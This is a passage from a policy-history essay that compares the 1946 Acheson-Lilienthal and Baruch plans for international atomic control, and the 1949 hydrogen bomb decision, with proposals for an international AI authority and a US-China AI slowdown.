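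Some of the board's technical assumptions did not last. The consultants expected prospectors to find more uranium, but thought that rich deposits formed only under very special geological conditions. By the 1950s, uranium was clearly more abundant than people had believed, and Summerscales writes that this made control of the mines unworkable. The consultants also thought that fusion on earth was out of reach for the foreseeable future, but the United States exploded a thermonuclear device six years later. Control of uranium would still have covered such weapons, because they need a fission bomb to set them off.

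The plan's assumption about "denaturing" was the first to fail. Denaturing meant mixing fissile material with another isotope of the same element, so that it would still work as reactor fuel but would not readily make a bomb. A government would need something like a smaller Oak Ridge to separate the isotopes again. The board relied on denaturing to make it safe for nations to run their own power reactors. Less than two weeks after publication, twelve Manhattan Project scientists, including Oppenheimer, said in a press statement that denaturing would not always prevent someone from making a weapon, though it would make the weapon much less effective, and that it could not provide adequate safety by itself (Department of State, *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, 1946).

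The idea was sound for uranium, since denaturing uranium-235 with uranium-238 lowers its enrichment, but it proved wrong for plutonium. In 1962 the United States successfully tested a bomb made with what it then classed as reactor-grade plutonium, which contains a large share of the unwanted isotopes.

### Warning time

The plan relied on the time a country would need to make its first useful bombs after seizing a plant. The consultants did not expect the Authority to defend its plants by force. A country could always overrun a plant on its own soil, and they thought a United Nations guard would be little more than a token.

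To secure that time, the Authority would distribute plants and stockpiles so as to keep a strategic balance among nations. It would keep its stocks of dangerous material as small as sensible engineering allowed, and denature them where it could. If a government seized the plant on its territory, other governments would know almost at once, and the aggressor would have a factory and some material but no weapons. According to *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, it would need "a year or more" to make enough bombs to have an important influence on a war. In that time other countries could go to war with the weapons they already had, or take over the Authority's plants on their own soil and begin making bombs themselves, so the aggressor would gain little or no head start.

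The board and the twelve scientists gave estimates for several routes to a bomb:

| Route | First sign | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Seize one of the Authority's plants | The seizure | A year or more, for enough bombs to matter in a war |
| Divert the fuel from a licensed power reactor | The reactor shuts down | Two or three years, for a small number of bombs |
| Purify denatured material, starting without a separation plant | Construction of the plant | One to three years, for a significant number of bombs |
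| Purify denatured material in a plant that already exists | Possibly none | Some months |

The last row points to a weakness in the plan, which had the Authority own separation plants and place them in several countries. The scientists warned against counting on denaturing for even a year's delay unless the world could be reasonably sure that no such plants existed. A government that hosted both an enrichment plant and a stock of denatured uranium might need only months to make a bomb after seizing them. The Authority could have reduced this danger by keeping the two in different countries, but that would have left it less free to balance its plants among nations.

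Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024), in *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, set out what a government should ask before it trusts any such regime. Among other things, it should ask how long a violation would take to discover, how long the violator would need to "break out" and whether other states could stop it in time. Their test amounts to an inequality:

discovery time + response time < breakout time

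If a state seized a plant, other states would discover it almost immediately and breakout would take at least a year, so they would have about a year to respond. Each main part of the 1946 plan improves one of these three times. Banning the operation itself shortens discovery, keeping stocks small and denatured lengthens breakout, and placing plants on rivals' territory speeds up the rivals' response. However, the board did not say who would decide to act during that year or what they would do, and the warning would be of little use if governments spent the year arguing.

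### The handover of American bombs and knowledge

The United States had all the plants and all the bombs in 1946, so it would have to give up the most. The consultants and Acheson's committee proposed that it do so in stages:

1. During the United Nations talks, it would disclose enough theory for other governments to judge the plan.
2. When the Authority came into being, it would receive most of the remaining science.
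3. When the Authority took over industrial production, it would receive the practical know-how for the plants.
4. Last of all, when the Authority was ready to do research on explosives, it would learn how to build a bomb.

Control of physical assets would be transferred in a similar order, from raw materials to production plants to explosives. If the plan collapsed partway through, the United States would still have plants on its own soil and would be in no worse a position than any other country.

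Acheson's committee thought the earliest disclosures might save up to a year for a country with the industry and raw materials to build a bomb within five years, but it seriously doubted that any country except Britain or Canada could work that fast. The consultants argued that the American monopoly would end anyway and that the situation would change profoundly within five to twenty years. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb less than three and a half years later.

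The order of the stages favoured the United States. The Authority would first survey and take control of uranium around the world, which meant sending foreign geologists into Soviet territory early on. Meanwhile, the United States could continue making bombs until a date that the plan left open. The consultants thought the schedule might determine whether other nations accepted the plan but would not affect whether it worked, so they left the schedule to the negotiators. Bernard Baruch, who took the plan to the United Nations in June 1946, made it even harder to accept by adding punishments that no country could veto.

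### What an international AI authority could own

Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager revive the idea under the name "International Monopoly". A single international body would hold the resources that states or companies need to develop "transformative AI", meaning AI that rapidly changes a whole area of social or economic life. The body might control the supply chain for advanced chips, monitor where the chips go and keep its training methods secret. Much of the coding and data analysis could happen outside the body, as long as nobody could build transformative AI without it. Emery-Xu and colleagues think it is too early to choose the best option, but they find a club modelled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty the most feasible.

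In this proposal, chips take the place of uranium. The comparison is reasonable for manufacturing, because only one company, ASML, makes the machines that print the most advanced chips. It is weaker once the chips leave the factory. In 1946 uranium and thorium had few commercial uses, so the Authority would have displaced little business. AI chips are already in private data centres that serve paying customers. An authority that bought or seized them would take over a large part of the economy, while one that controlled only new chips would leave existing ones with companies and states.

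Drawing the line between dangerous and safe activities is harder for AI. The obvious candidates for the dangerous list are the largest training runs and the use of AI to do AI research. A small research reactor was safe because it physically could not produce enough material for a bomb. A general AI model has no comparable limit, because a model that can find and fix flaws in a company's software can also help someone attack it.

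Like the 1946 board, Emery-Xu and colleagues prefer a simple rule to one that tries to sort good uses from bad, because inspectors would find violations sooner if they did not have to argue about purposes. They suggest prohibiting all computing above a stated level. But a fixed limit would become less useful over time. They cite an estimate that every six months, improved algorithms halve the computing power needed to train an image-recognition model. At that rate, the same result would take one sixty-fourth of the computing power after three years, so the authority would have to keep lowering the limit.

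*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) includes a proposal similar to denaturing. To prevent AI from automating forbidden research, an agreement might limit computer code to 5 percent of a model's training data and require the model to score below a set level on tests of AI research. Such a model could still translate documents or answer medical questions. But writing software is one of the main things customers pay AI companies for, so the restriction would cost far more than adding an isotope to reactor fuel. It might also be easier to reverse, since someone with the model's weights could train it further on code, usually with much less compute than the original training.

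Other proposals keep part of the 1946 plan. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) combines an international agency and an agreement on chips with a US-led partnership of allies to develop frontier AI. This would pool development only among allies. In 1946 the consultants observed that as long as every atomic plant was in the United States, other nations had to rely on America's peaceful intentions or start secret programmes. China would face the same choice with an allied AI project. Hatz reports the related criticism that clubs of advanced states deepen the divide between countries with a technology and those without it.

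The staged handover might also be harder to arrange. An AI authority could start with a register of chips, then take over data centres, and receive the leading developers' weights and methods last. The leading country would hesitate at each step. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect agreements that put competitors on an equal footing to be easiest before anyone pulls far ahead. A government unsure whether it will win a race has more reason to accept limits on it than one that is already far ahead, as the United States was in 1946.

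### How much warning remains

The 1946 plan offered a year of warning because turning a seized plant and its materials into weapons would be slow. Suppose an international AI project had data centres in several countries, and one host government seized the centre on its soil. If the trained weights were there in usable form, that government would have both the model and the chips to run it, so breakout would take hours or days. If the weights were somewhere else, it would have to train its own model, which might take months and would give the other members time to respond.

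An AI authority would therefore want to keep usable weights away from any single host, perhaps by encrypting them so that several governments had to unlock them together. This would weaken the balance that the consultants wanted. The consultants could safely give every major power a plant because each would need a year to exploit it. Giving every major power a copy of the same model would also keep the powers equal, but the model could then be stolen from more places.

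Theft is a worse problem than seizure. Copying a model's weights leaves the original in place, so the owners may not notice the theft, or may notice only after breakout. The thief would still need chips to run the model on a large scale, so controlling chips would limit the damage, but it would not alert anyone to the theft. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* proposes securing algorithms and data as well, but acknowledges that this would delay forbidden projects only at first and would give no continuing assurance that they had not advanced.

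Emery-Xu and colleagues describe two possible safeguards. A training run could require digital keys from several major powers, so that none could train a model without the others' consent. The body could also place its data centres where any major power could destroy them with a conventional strike, as a "killswitch" for the whole project. Both safeguards would work best before a dangerous model exists, because neither could recall weights that someone had already copied. A power that expected to lose influence over the project might also use the killswitch.

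*AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* describes a proposal by Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of the *AI 2027* scenario, for a verified deal between the United States and China that would prohibit "intelligence explosions", in which AI improves very quickly. Like the 1946 plan, the deal is meant to provide more time, but it would have to do so by slowing development itself, because a trained model can be used as a weapon without a long conversion.

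### Concentration of power

A body with sole control of a decisive technology might abuse it, or a group of states might take over the body and shut others out. Emery-Xu and colleagues raise these objections to their own proposal. They also expect countries in the Global South to distrust an authority that rich countries run.

The consultants of 1946 also worried about centralising so much authority that the security gained would not seem worth it, so their plan left as much research and power generation as possible to nations and companies. They suggested that a United Nations organ, perhaps the Security Council, oversee the Authority roughly as Congress oversees American agencies. They also wanted the Authority's staff to come from many countries.

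Emery-Xu and colleagues reply that shared keys and the killswitch would let member states stop the body from acting against them. They add that the body might lack the physical means to dominate anyone, just as an international scientific agency would have no way to deliver a nuclear warhead. This second reply is less convincing for superintelligence, because an AI authority could use its models to break into computers, influence politics or design weapons. Kokotajlo expects that robot armies commanded by a superintelligence would eventually hold the real military power.

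A better reply is that power may become concentrated anyway. Emery-Xu and colleagues note that the high cost of training favours large developers, and that a developer with a clear lead could use its AI to extend that lead. If one company or government would otherwise take control, an international body with some accountability could be the safer choice. But creating a monopoly would create the danger its supporters want to manage if several developers would otherwise stay roughly level. The case for an AI authority therefore depends partly on a forecast about competition, unlike the case for the atomic one.

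The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American research institute, argues that AI arms control would be a mistake because technology races are about politics and American and Chinese aims for the world order are fundamentally opposed. The consultants had instead placed much of their hope in removing the rivalry over dangerous activities by taking those activities out of national hands. If the institute is right, a shared AI project would not end the suspicion between its members. The consultants did allow for lasting suspicion, designing the 1946 plan to leave countries reasonably secure if cooperation broke down. But they had no solution to the problem of getting rival governments to trust one another enough to set it up.

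## The Baruch Plan and the Soviet refusal, 1946

Truman entrusted Oppenheimer's plan to Bernard Baruch, a financier in his seventies who had advised Woodrow Wilson and Roosevelt but had played no part in writing the plan. Truman would not give up American bombs without a guarantee that the Soviet Union could not build its own, and according to Los Alamos National Laboratory he trusted Baruch to defend American interests.

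Baruch took a revised plan to the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission, which the General Assembly had created in January 1946 to propose a system of control. The Commission's members were the eleven states on the Security Council and Canada. They decided by majority vote but could only make recommendations to the Security Council, where each of the five great powers had a veto.

### Baruch's alterations

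Baruch kept most of the consultants' design in his speech of 14 June, which Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946) reproduces. An international Authority would still run the dangerous plants, license the safe ones and do all research on atomic explosives. The main differences concerned punishment and mines.

| Subject | Consultants' plan, March 1946 | Baruch's version, June 1946 | Baruch's reason |
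|---|---|---|---|
| Penalties | None; other states would respond during the warning time | "Immediate, swift, and sure punishment" | Treaties that merely renounced a weapon had failed before |
| Veto | No change proposed | No great power could veto the punishment of a violator | A violator could finish a bomb while the Security Council argued |
| Uranium survey | One of the Authority's first tasks | Still one of its first tasks, and a condition for planning production | Nobody could share out production fairly without knowing where the ore was |
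| Mines | The Authority would own or lease them | The Authority would control the ore, but private firms could keep the mines | Deposits varied, and control should disturb existing business as little as possible |

Baruch wanted penalties for five offences: having or using a bomb, having or separating material for one, seizing the Authority's property, interfering with its work, and running a dangerous project without its licence. Governments would fix the penalties in advance. He also suggested holding individuals responsible, as the Allies were then doing at Nuremberg. The Carnegie Endowment (2005) notes that automatic punishment went much further than the March report.

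Baruch's estimate was similar to the consultants'. He thought a government that seized one of the Authority's plants might make a bomb in twelve months, or much sooner if it had prepared in secret. The consultants had considered a year long enough for other countries to arm themselves. But Baruch told the Commission that "the bomb does not wait upon debate," and he thought a year was too short if the violator could use the debate to block any action.

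Baruch left the veto in place on every other subject, but even this narrow exception was serious for Moscow. Britain, Canada, China, Brazil and Mexico all supported his approach when members gave their first reactions on 19 June, according to a cable from the Australian delegation to the United Nations (1946). Without a veto, a majority like that could find the Soviet Union guilty and order its punishment.

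The clause probably would not have made anyone safer. No vote could make a great power accept punishment without a war, and the Commission later acknowledged in its report that a grave violation might give other states the right to act in self-defence. Baruch wanted "an international law with teeth in it", partly because he thought the public would have no faith in a treaty that only outlawed the bomb.

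Baruch's softer position on mines also weakened the plan. If private firms kept their mines, inspectors would again have to track where the ore went, which the consultants had tried to avoid.

In return, the United States would stop making bombs, dispose of those it had and give the Authority its full knowledge of how to produce atomic energy. It would do this only after the control system was working and the punishments were in force, and Baruch gave no date.

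### Gromyko's counter-plan

Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet representative, replied on 19 June with a plan that reversed the order, so that governments would ban the bomb first and design the controls afterwards. Gromyko (1946), in *Draft international convention to prohibit the production and employment of weapons*, asked states to promise never to use, make or keep atomic weapons. They would also destroy all existing weapons within three months, which would have affected only the United States because no other country had any.

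States would have six months to pass laws against violations, according to *Russian Views on Atomic Energy*, a newspaper report in the National Library of New Zealand. Gromyko also told the Commission that no country could keep the secret of atomic energy indefinitely. The consultants had used the same point in March to argue for international ownership, but Gromyko concluded that countries should exchange information.

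Gromyko proposed one committee to organise the exchange of scientific knowledge, including industrial methods and the location of raw materials, and another to study inspection and sanctions, so he did not reject controls altogether. But the convention would bind the United States before the second committee had produced anything that bound the Soviet Union. He also stressed unanimity among the great powers, which meant keeping the veto.

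In July the Soviet delegate explained that each state would punish its own violators. The Dutch delegate answered that prohibitions alone had failed before, according to *Soviet's Proposal*, a press report in Papers Past. This objection seems decisive, because a law against private bomb-makers would not restrain a government that had ordered the bomb itself, which was the main fear.

The American government had another reason to refuse. In *The Baruch Plan*, a study for the US Congress, Wu (1972) writes that Washington demobilised hastily after the war and then tried to use the bomb as a substitute for large numbers of troops. Gromyko's schedule would have removed that substitute in three months and left the Soviet army as it was.

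### The vote of 30 December 1946

The Commission's scientists agreed more easily than its diplomats. A committee with one scientific adviser from each member state met almost daily in August and adopted its report unanimously on 26 September. It found no technical reason to think that effective control was impossible, but did not address whether control was politically possible. The Soviet adviser voted in favour, with the reservation that the committee had worked from limited information.

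The Soviet position on inspection then softened. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, by the historian David Holloway, traces this change through Stalin's papers. On 12 October, Dmitrii Skobeltsyn, a scientific adviser to the Soviet delegation, warned Moscow that its "passive defense" made the Soviet Union look opposed to any verification. Later that month, Stalin told an American journalist that strict international control was necessary. In November, he approved a proposal from Vyacheslav Molotov, the foreign minister, for permanent control through special inspection bodies in the Security Council system.

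By December the two sides seemed much closer. Kihss (1946), in a dispatch to the New York Herald Tribune, called the veto over punishments the only major disagreement left. Gromyko now accepted that inspectors could make their own decisions by majority vote. But he still wanted prompt, separate work on a treaty banning the bomb, while the majority would accept a ban only as part of a complete system of control.

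The UN Atomic Energy Commission held its final vote on 30 December 1946. Kihss, reporting that day from the meeting at Lake Success in New York, timed the vote at 3:27 in the afternoon, and the Australian delegation cabled the result home the same day. The Carnegie Endowment and the Department of Energy's *International Control* both date the vote to 31 December. That date comes from the report that members had voted on, the Commission's *Report to the Security Council* (1946), which is dated 31 December. Wu puts the report in December 1947.

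Ten members voted in favour, none voted against, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. Because the vote took place in the Commission, it did not involve a Soviet veto. Baruch left his post on 4 January 1947, five days after the vote. Truman, in *Letter Accepting Resignation of Bernard M. Baruch*, called the result a tribute to the fairness of the American proposal. The Security Council was still discussing the report on 14 February, according to the minutes of its *Hundred and Sixth Meeting* (1947), and in March it asked the Commission for a second report.

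The ten governments had agreed on less than Truman's letter implies. They approved an interim report that set out principles, including the ban on using vetoes to protect violators, and decided that the Authority need not own the mines. They left its detailed powers, its finances and the move from national to international control for later. But they recommended that this move happen in agreed stages, with the Commission deciding when each was complete. Since the Commission voted by majority, the Soviet Union could expect to lose those votes as well.

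The talks continued for almost three more years. The Commission reported in May 1948 that it had reached a stalemate. The General Assembly endorsed the majority's plan that year by 40 votes to 6, according to a US government chronology in the archive of ICAAD, a human rights organisation. The talks ended in November 1949, soon after the first Soviet test.

### The staging problem

Each government's plan required the other to make the first major concession. The Soviet Union, a closed country, would have had to let foreign geologists map its uranium under Baruch's plan while the United States still had its bombs. Gromyko's plan required the United States to destroy those bombs before anyone had checked what the Soviet Union was building.

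An example with invented numbers shows why both sides held out. Having no agreement scores zero for each side. If the Soviet Union opens its territory, it loses 4 points because it exposes military targets and any secret programme, and the United States gains 2 points from what it learns. If the United States scraps its bombs, it loses 4 points and the Soviet Union gains 2 points in safety. If both countries act, each gains another 5 points by avoiding an arms race.

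| Outcome | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| No agreement | 0 | 0 |
| The Soviet Union opens up, but the United States keeps its bombs | +2 | −4 |
| The United States scraps its bombs, but the Soviet Union stays closed | −4 | +2 |
| Both steps | +3 | +3 |

Both governments would prefer the full agreement to none, since −4 + 2 + 5 = 3. But the side that moves first will end up at −4 if the other does not follow. Let *p* be its estimate of the chance that the other will follow. Its expected result is then

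3*p* − 4(1 − *p*) = 7*p* − 4,

which is above zero only if *p* is more than 4/7, or about 57 percent. The side that waits takes no such risk. It also has little to gain from keeping its word, because once the other side has moved, it gets 3 points for following and 2 for doing nothing.

Smaller steps would help. If the two sides divided each concession into four equal parts and took turns, the side that had just moved would never be more than 1.5 points behind the other, compared with 6 points if it made its whole concession at once.

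The American plan had stages, but the two sides' concessions did not alternate in this way. Geologists would survey Soviet mines near the start, and the United States would scrap its bombs at the end. Some concessions were also difficult to divide or reverse. The Soviet Union could not hide its mines again after a survey, but American scientists would still know how to build a bomb after the existing ones were gone.

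The example also assumes that both governments wanted the finished agreement. If avoiding an arms race was worth only 1 point to Stalin, the full agreement would have left him at −1, and he would have refused it whatever the order of the steps.

### Whether a better offer would have worked

Stalin probably did not want the talks to end in an agreement. In August 1945, ten months before Baruch presented his plan, he had started a crash programme to build a bomb. Holloway shows that Stalin and Molotov followed the talks closely, but warns against concluding that they thought an agreement possible or even desirable. They also wanted to deny the United States any political advantage from its nuclear monopoly, and proposing a reasonable-sounding alternative to the Baruch Plan served that purpose whether or not anyone accepted it.

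Forty years after the talks, Gromyko was certain that Stalin would not have given up his own bomb. His recollection needs some caution because he was an old man who had long known the outcome, but it fits the timing of the Soviet programme. Gromyko added that Stalin understood that Truman would not give up atomic weapons either. Stalin may therefore have resisted partly because he expected the United States to keep its weapons, and a more convincing American offer might have reduced that part of his resistance.

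Soviet espionage reduced what the United States had to offer. According to the Wilson Center, Igor Kurchatov, the scientific head of the Soviet programme, drew up requests for technical information, and he and his colleagues assessed what Klaus Fuchs and other spies sent back. Baruch was offering American know-how as a reward for accepting international control, but the Soviet Union already had a detailed description of the plutonium bomb and could use it without admitting inspectors.

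Baruch could still have made a better offer. He could have dropped the clause on the veto and relied on the right of self-defence. He could have named a date for the end of American bomb production, or offered to suspend it during the talks. Instead, the United States tested two atomic bombs at Bikini Atoll in July 1946, a few weeks after his speech. A more generous offer would have taken away Gromyko's best arguments and shown more clearly whether Moscow was interested. But any version of the plan would have needed foreign inspectors and managers, whom the Soviet government had the strongest reasons to keep out.

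Not all historians who criticise the American side think it threw away a likely agreement. Wu faults the negotiators for relying too much on a technical scheme and paying too little attention to what the Soviet Union required, but also attributes the failure partly to the upheavals of the late 1940s. Gregg Herken, in *The Winning Weapon*, traces much of American policy to a mistaken belief that the monopoly would last for many years. According to Atomic Archive, Vannevar Bush and his colleague James Conant had warned in September 1944 that the lead would last no more than three or four years. If the government had believed them, it would have had more reason to bargain while its lead still gave it something to trade.

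Other historians think the two governments were too far apart for better terms to matter. Barton Bernstein argued in the 1970s that neither was prepared to take the risks the other demanded. Campbell Craig and Sergey Radchenko, in *The Atomic Bomb and the Origins of the Cold War*, argue that only complete cooperation could have protected anyone from so destructive a weapon, and that no two states were less ready for it. News of Soviet atomic spies also made concessions politically dangerous for Truman.

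Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure "overdetermined", meaning it had more than enough causes. They cite conflicting interests around the world, very different expectations of an agreement and mistrust that had been growing since early 1945. They think that by mid-1946 the American administration itself had given up whatever hope it had of an agreement. They acknowledge that historians have done much less work on the Soviet side, so new documents could still change the case for a missed chance, though the documents Holloway describes mostly count against it.

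The best argument for a missed chance concerns 1944, when Bohr wanted to approach Stalin before the bomb existed and before the Soviet crash programme began. By June 1946 Stalin had seen what the bomb did to Hiroshima and had committed his government to building one, so better terms from Baruch would have come too late to test Bohr's idea.

A weaker agreement might have been possible later. In June 1947 the Soviet Union submitted new proposals on control, and Bertrand Goldschmidt, a French nuclear official, later asked whether they had been a forerunner of the NPT. But allowing countries to run their own plants under inspection would have meant accepting the system that Oppenheimer and the other consultants had rejected as unsafe. It also would not have stopped the Soviet bomb unless Stalin was willing to end his programme. As late as November 1948, Soviet delegates had instructions to treat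 quotas on atomic production as useless unless the weapons were prohibited.

### What this means for Markey's argument

In 1946 the United States adopted a version of Oppenheimer's plan for international control as official policy. Ten governments voted for its principles, but the Soviet Union refused to accept them. Markey's first premise, that the United States rejected Oppenheimer's advice, is therefore wrong about international control in that year.

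Markey could fairly reply that Baruch spoiled Oppenheimer's plan. Baruch added the penalties and the attack on the veto, which gave the Soviet Union an easy reason to refuse. But this objection supports a weaker conclusion than Markey wants. If Stalin intended to build a bomb in any case, Oppenheimer's original plan would not have stopped him, though it might have left the two countries less hostile while they built their arsenals.

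Zaidi and Dafoe draw nine lessons from these years for anyone trying to control a powerful technology. The most encouraging is that proposals that would normally seem naive can become official policy. They count seven plans for international control between July 1944 and June 1946, from Bohr's to Gromyko's. They also warn that supporters of such plans will have different motives, and that it is possible, and may be crucial, to win over "realists", who think mainly about national power. Baruch's appointment shows a drawback of winning them over. Having him in charge made it easier for a sceptical president to support the plan, but he then used his position to change it.

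Several of their lessons concern how governments make decisions. Secrecy and security will be central, and public opinion will have a strong influence. Technical experts can shape policy, although opponents may call them politically naive. Officials mostly improvise under domestic pressure, with short-term aims and poor information, rather than follow a grand strategy. The two remaining lessons are that it is hard to agree on a workable scheme and that trying to cooperate can itself cause strategic, diplomatic, political and technological losses. In the staging example, the side that moves first can end up worse off than if nobody had negotiated.

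### Beijing and the American calls for a slowdown

In 2025, Boudreaux and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, drew a lesson for AI from this history: rivals reject terms that freeze one side's lead. The Chinese government's response to American calls for a slowdown in September 2026 fits this lesson quite well. In his call, Dario Amodei of Anthropic had also demanded that Washington keep restricting sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China.

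Guo Jiakun, a spokesperson for the Chinese foreign ministry, answered that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt the global governance of AI, as the Los Angeles Times' *Beijing hits back at calls to curb China's AI development* (2026) reported. Guo said all parties should work together, but the ministry did not offer to slow down. It described AI as important to the well-being of all humanity and wanted its development to be "open and inclusive", according to NDTV Profit's *China Differs On Anthropic CEO's AI Slowdown Call*.

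The state-run newspaper Global Times was blunter, dismissing the essay in an editorial as a "Cold War playbook" for AI, full of provisions to contain China. The same week, China's commerce ministry accused the United States of seeking to monopolize the AI industry. Molotov made a similar argument in October 1946, when he condemned the Baruch Plan as a way to keep the American atomic monopoly and warned that other countries might get bombs of their own.

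The commerce ministry was responding to an accusation by US security agencies that Chinese developers had used "distillation" on a large scale to extract the abilities of American models. In distillation, a developer trains one model on the answers of another. The ministry called the accusation groundless and said that many AI companies use the technique. If Chinese firms can acquire American advances this way, an offer to share technology in exchange for restraint will be worth less to Beijing, much as spying made Baruch's offer worth less to Stalin.

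Chinese officials have acknowledged the risks of AI. The head of the Ministry of State Security called for faster work on a system to prevent and manage them, and Xi Jinping has proposed a global framework for governing AI. Like the Soviet statements of 1946, these could reflect a real wish for an agreement or an effort to look more reasonable than the Americans. Holloway could compare Soviet speeches with Stalin's private cables, but outsiders have no comparable record of what Chinese leaders say in private. The practical way to find out would be to offer China an agreement that did not leave it behind.

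Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute explained to the Associated Press why the September proposals did not pass this test. If the United States wants China to cooperate on safety while limiting its access to the most advanced computing power, Beijing will ask what that cooperation would involve. Each government, she said, wants to keep the other from gaining a technological chokepoint over it.

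### A lead of months instead of a monopoly

The United States had the only atomic bombs in 1946, but it has no monopoly on advanced AI. The best Chinese models are some months behind the best American ones, though by some measures they are just as capable, and they are often cheaper to use.

Under the Baruch Plan, the Soviet Union would have given up its programme before it had a single bomb, while the United States kept its own until the end. A freeze on AI development should be easier to accept. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* points out that a state either has a nuclear weapon or does not, and even an old one transforms its position, whereas the strategic value of AI rises by degrees. A country that stopped a few months behind would still have powerful models to use in its economy and armed forces.

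Whether China would gain or lose from a freeze depends on whether it is catching up or falling further behind. Suppose it is six months behind. If its developers advance 20 percent faster than the Americans, they will catch up in two and a half years, and a two-year freeze would keep them from closing 4.8 months of the gap. If they advance 20 percent more slowly, they will fall another 2.4 months behind each year, and a freeze would prevent that. The Soviet Union was catching up in 1946, as its government knew, so it stood to lose from a freeze. The Chinese government may well be unsure which case applies today, and uncertainty can make a limit more attractive.

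The United States and China also have similar things to trade, since both have chips, data centres and advanced models. In 1946 the United States would have given up bombs and the Soviet Union secrecy, and nobody could say how many bombs a uranium survey was worth. Today the two countries could register their largest data centres on the same day, or each admit inspectors to one of them, so neither would have to act much before the other. The exchange would still not be perfectly even, because inspectors might learn more from the leader's methods than from its rival's.

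Chip controls make such an exchange harder. If both countries paused training more capable models while the controls stayed in place, American companies could keep collecting advanced chips and would have a larger advantage when the pause ended. China would probably ask for the controls to end early. The United States would want to keep them until inspection was working, because it could not take back chips it had already sold. As a compromise, the United States could release chips in batches as China opened its data centres, with each batch small enough that losing it would not decide the race.

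A small gap would be much less reassuring if both governments came to believe that the next few months of progress would be decisive. The first country to achieve superintelligence or recursive self-improvement might gain an advantage that the second could never overcome. AI's value would then look more like the bomb's in 1946, and the country slightly behind would again have a strong reason to reject a freeze. A proposal to stop well before that point would require less of both sides than one made just short of it.

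## The decision to build the hydrogen bomb, 1949 to 1954

Markey's claim that the United States rejected Oppenheimer's advice is most accurate for the hydrogen bomb. In October 1949 Oppenheimer and his fellow advisers urged the Atomic Energy Commission not to develop it. Three months later Truman ordered the Commission to go ahead.

The dispute began with the first Soviet atomic test, which Truman announced on 23 September 1949. Many scientists had forecast its timing, but Herbert York recalls in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* that the test astonished most officials and members of Congress.

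On 5 October 1949 Lewis Strauss, one of the five members of the Atomic Energy Commission, proposed responding to the first Soviet atomic test with an intensive effort on the hydrogen bomb, then known as "the Super". He was prepared to spend as much as the first atomic weapons had cost. Edward Teller had promoted the idea for years, and he and Ernest Lawrence were soon lobbying for it in Washington. Senator Brien McMahon, who chaired Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, was lobbying for it too. At Strauss's request, the Commission asked Oppenheimer's General Advisory Committee for its opinion.

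### The advisers' report

Eight of the committee's nine members met on 29 and 30 October, while Glenn Seaborg was in Europe. They considered a design in which a fission bomb would heat deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, until its nuclei fused and released energy. The design would almost certainly also need tritium, a still heavier and much scarcer form, to help start the reaction.

The General Advisory Committee (1949) thought a concerted effort had a better than even chance of producing a hydrogen bomb within five years. Designers could not tell from theory alone whether a design worked, so they would have to build one and explode it. A working design would have no natural limit on its power, because designers could keep adding cheap deuterium until the bomb was too big to deliver.

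More energy does not bring a proportionate increase in destruction. The radius of blast damage grows roughly with the cube root of the energy released, so the damaged area grows with the two-thirds power:

area ratio = (energy ratio)^(2/3)

A bomb with 100 times the energy of a fission bomb would destroy about 22 times the area, and one with 1,000 times the energy about 100 times the area. The committee gave almost the same range, 20 to 100 times. It could not say whether the Super would destroy more area per dollar than fission bombs. The Super would also need tritium, made in reactors that could otherwise produce plutonium.

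All eight members hoped to avoid developing the hydrogen bomb and agreed that an all-out effort would be wrong at that moment. But they disagreed about whether the United States should renounce the weapon unconditionally.

Six members, including Oppenheimer and James Conant, signed a majority annex saying that the Super should never be built. They thought that using it would mean deciding to kill a vast number of civilians, and that it "might become a weapon of genocide". They also argued that an American programme would not deter the Soviet Union from building the Super, and that if Moscow used one, retaliation with the large American stock of atomic bombs would be "comparably effective". They therefore believed the United States could give up the weapon without becoming less safe, and might limit the fear of war by setting an example.

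Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi condemned the weapon even more strongly in a minority annex, calling it "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light". Their practical proposal was more cautious. They wanted the president to tell the world that starting such a programme was wrong, and to invite other nations to join a pledge not to develop the weapon. They thought existing instruments would very probably detect a test by a country that broke the pledge, and that the United States could retaliate with its atomic bombs.

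York notes that the Super was the only type of nuclear weapon that the committee opposed. In the report advising against it, the committee also asked the Commission to study new plants for making fissile material and to speed up work on atomic weapons for the battlefield. It strongly favoured "boosting", which uses a small amount of fusion fuel to make a fission bomb more efficient. If Truman had followed all its advice, the United States would still have built up a much larger arsenal, so this case gives only limited support to Markey's claim that the arms race followed from rejecting Oppenheimer.

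### The case for building it

Three of the five commissioners, including the chairman, David Lilienthal, sided with the advisers. Lilienthal thought that Americans already overvalued atomic weapons as an easy answer to their security problems, and that the Super would make this worse. Henry Smyth argued that waiting would be easier to reverse than going ahead at full speed. Strauss and Gordon Dean disagreed. They wanted to approach Moscow secretly about controls on all weapons of mass destruction, and to build the bomb if that failed and the military agreed.

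The Atomic Energy Commission's *Development of a “Super” Bomb* (1949), the memorandum that took these views to Truman, also lists technical points on which all five commissioners agreed. Several of these points favoured restraint. By 1956, building the Super might not let the United States destroy a much larger area than making more fission bombs would. A ship could deliver a bomb too large for any aircraft, which might make the United States more vulnerable than the Soviet Union. But the commissioners agreed that Soviet scientists knew the general ideas and could probably build the weapon about as fast as Americans could.

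The case for building the bomb was based on that last point. The Joint Chiefs of Staff (1949) wrote that a Soviet hydrogen bomb without an American one "would be intolerable", and that American restraint would not prevent anyone else from developing the weapon. They thought these considerations decisively outweighed the moral objections.

Strauss (1949), in *Letter to President Harry S Truman*, added that a government of atheists would hardly give up a weapon on moral grounds. He thought the Soviet programme might already be well advanced. He also thought the announcement the advisers wanted was dangerous, because Soviet leaders would not believe it and might see hostile intent if the United States reversed it during a crisis.

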